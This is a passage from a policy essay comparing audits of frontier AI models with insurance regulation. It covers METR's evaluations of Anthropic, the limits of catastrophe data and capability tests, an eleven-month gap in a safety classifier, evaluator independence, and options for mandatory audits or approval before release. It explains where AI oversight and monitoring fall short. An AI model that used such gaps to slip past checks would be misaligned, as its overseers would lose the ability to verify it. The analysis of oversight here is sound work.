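Audits of frontier AI could use a confidential channel like the one between the NAIC's staff and the states. METR has seen evidence that it can't publish. If it could pass that evidence to the Commission or to New York's new office, a body with legal powers would see it too. Developers should find this easier to accept than publication, since their stated worry is about rivals.

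But secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to notice what the reviewers failed to check. A confidential NAIC report gives no assurance about proxies, and outsiders know this only because the NAIC publishes its manual. The evidence can stay confidential as long as the scope of the review, the methods and the verdict are public. METR's statements about what Anthropic redacted are a good model that insurance regulators could copy.

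### Where the comparison fails

An insurer's prediction can be checked against actual claims within a year or so. If it expects customers in South to cost 180 each and they cost 150, the claims records will show the difference. Almost no comparable data exist for catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer claims that a model has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year of use. By the rule of thumb for paired tests, supporting that claim from experience alone would take about 300 years of use without a catastrophe, counting each model separately. Twelve models used safely for a year each would rule out only a risk above about 22%. Even that figure assumes the models are alike, but each new model is usually more capable than the last.

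Capability tests are the usual substitute, but they are nearing the limit of what they can measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR couldn't use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. Similarly, if an insurer's records stopped at claims of $10,000, an auditor would know that some losses were larger, but not by how much.

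Auditors of frontier models also lack a list of inputs. A model may respond to tools and files that its developer never anticipated, so an auditor can test one use thoroughly and learn little about others.

For some frontier claims, though, the comparison works well. Paired tests of a chatbot's outputs can show whether it steers bereaved users to expensive policies, without any catastrophe data. The same goes for whether a safeguard is running. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier connected with chemical and biological risks. This resembles Homesite's missing bankruptcy screen, and rerunning saved cases that the safeguard should block would help catch such gaps.

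Colorado's long delay over its testing rule for insurers is also a warning, because it shows that a legislature can order tests years before anyone has one worth requiring. New York's office would benefit from trying any proposed audit on models with known faults before writing it into a rule. Such a trial is inexpensive, and nobody seems to have run one on Colorado's draft.

### Whether to make audits compulsory

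Supporters of mandatory audits argue that voluntary ones leave too much to the developer's discretion. Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, urged the Commission to make its procedures robust enough for "rigorous, independent evaluations" and effective enforcement against providers who break the rules. Amodei wants every frontier company to host embedded evaluators to check its commitments and report incidents.

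Gyges thinks that embedding METR could make oversight worse, arguing that METR isn't independent, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. If the public mistakes such a reviewer for the equivalent of a bank supervisor, the review gives false assurance and may delay real supervision.

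METR's October review is some evidence against the harshest version of this objection, because it severely criticized the report even though Anthropic could have blocked publication. But the objection still holds. The public can't see a review that a company has vetoed, and a good result from one reviewer is little evidence about the next. The objection supports giving reviewers legal authority and hardly counts against audits themselves.

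Licensing could address evaluators' ties to AI companies by setting minimum standards of independence and skill. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence under Anthropic's draft bill. But people who can evaluate frontier models are probably even scarcer than actuaries, and they tend to have worked at the companies or to know people who work there. A strict rule on social ties might exclude most qualified reviewers in its first years, so it would make sense to start by banning financial interests and requiring disclosure of other ties. Anthropic's criteria already rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company.

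Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power. An audit costing a hundred times the cap on Upstart's monitorship would come to 0.035% of that. The same audit could be ruinous for a small company, a problem New York's amendment partly addresses. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law now uses revenue rather than computing power to decide which developers count as large and face the additional duties.

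Approval before release is the most demanding option, and it would have forced Anthropic to repair the February report before relying on it. However, a state using the wrong test could also have approved the two-district insurer's prices, and that kind of approval protects the company more than the public.

The hardest cases would be those with inconclusive evidence, as in METR's October review. A strict approval rule holds a model back until its developer produces better evidence, which may take months and give an advantage to a less careful rival elsewhere. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the model goes on sale unless the government can prove an imminent catastrophe. A workable middle course would be a limited release, in which the regulator appoints the reviewer and sets a deadline for the developer to supply the missing evidence or withdraw the model.
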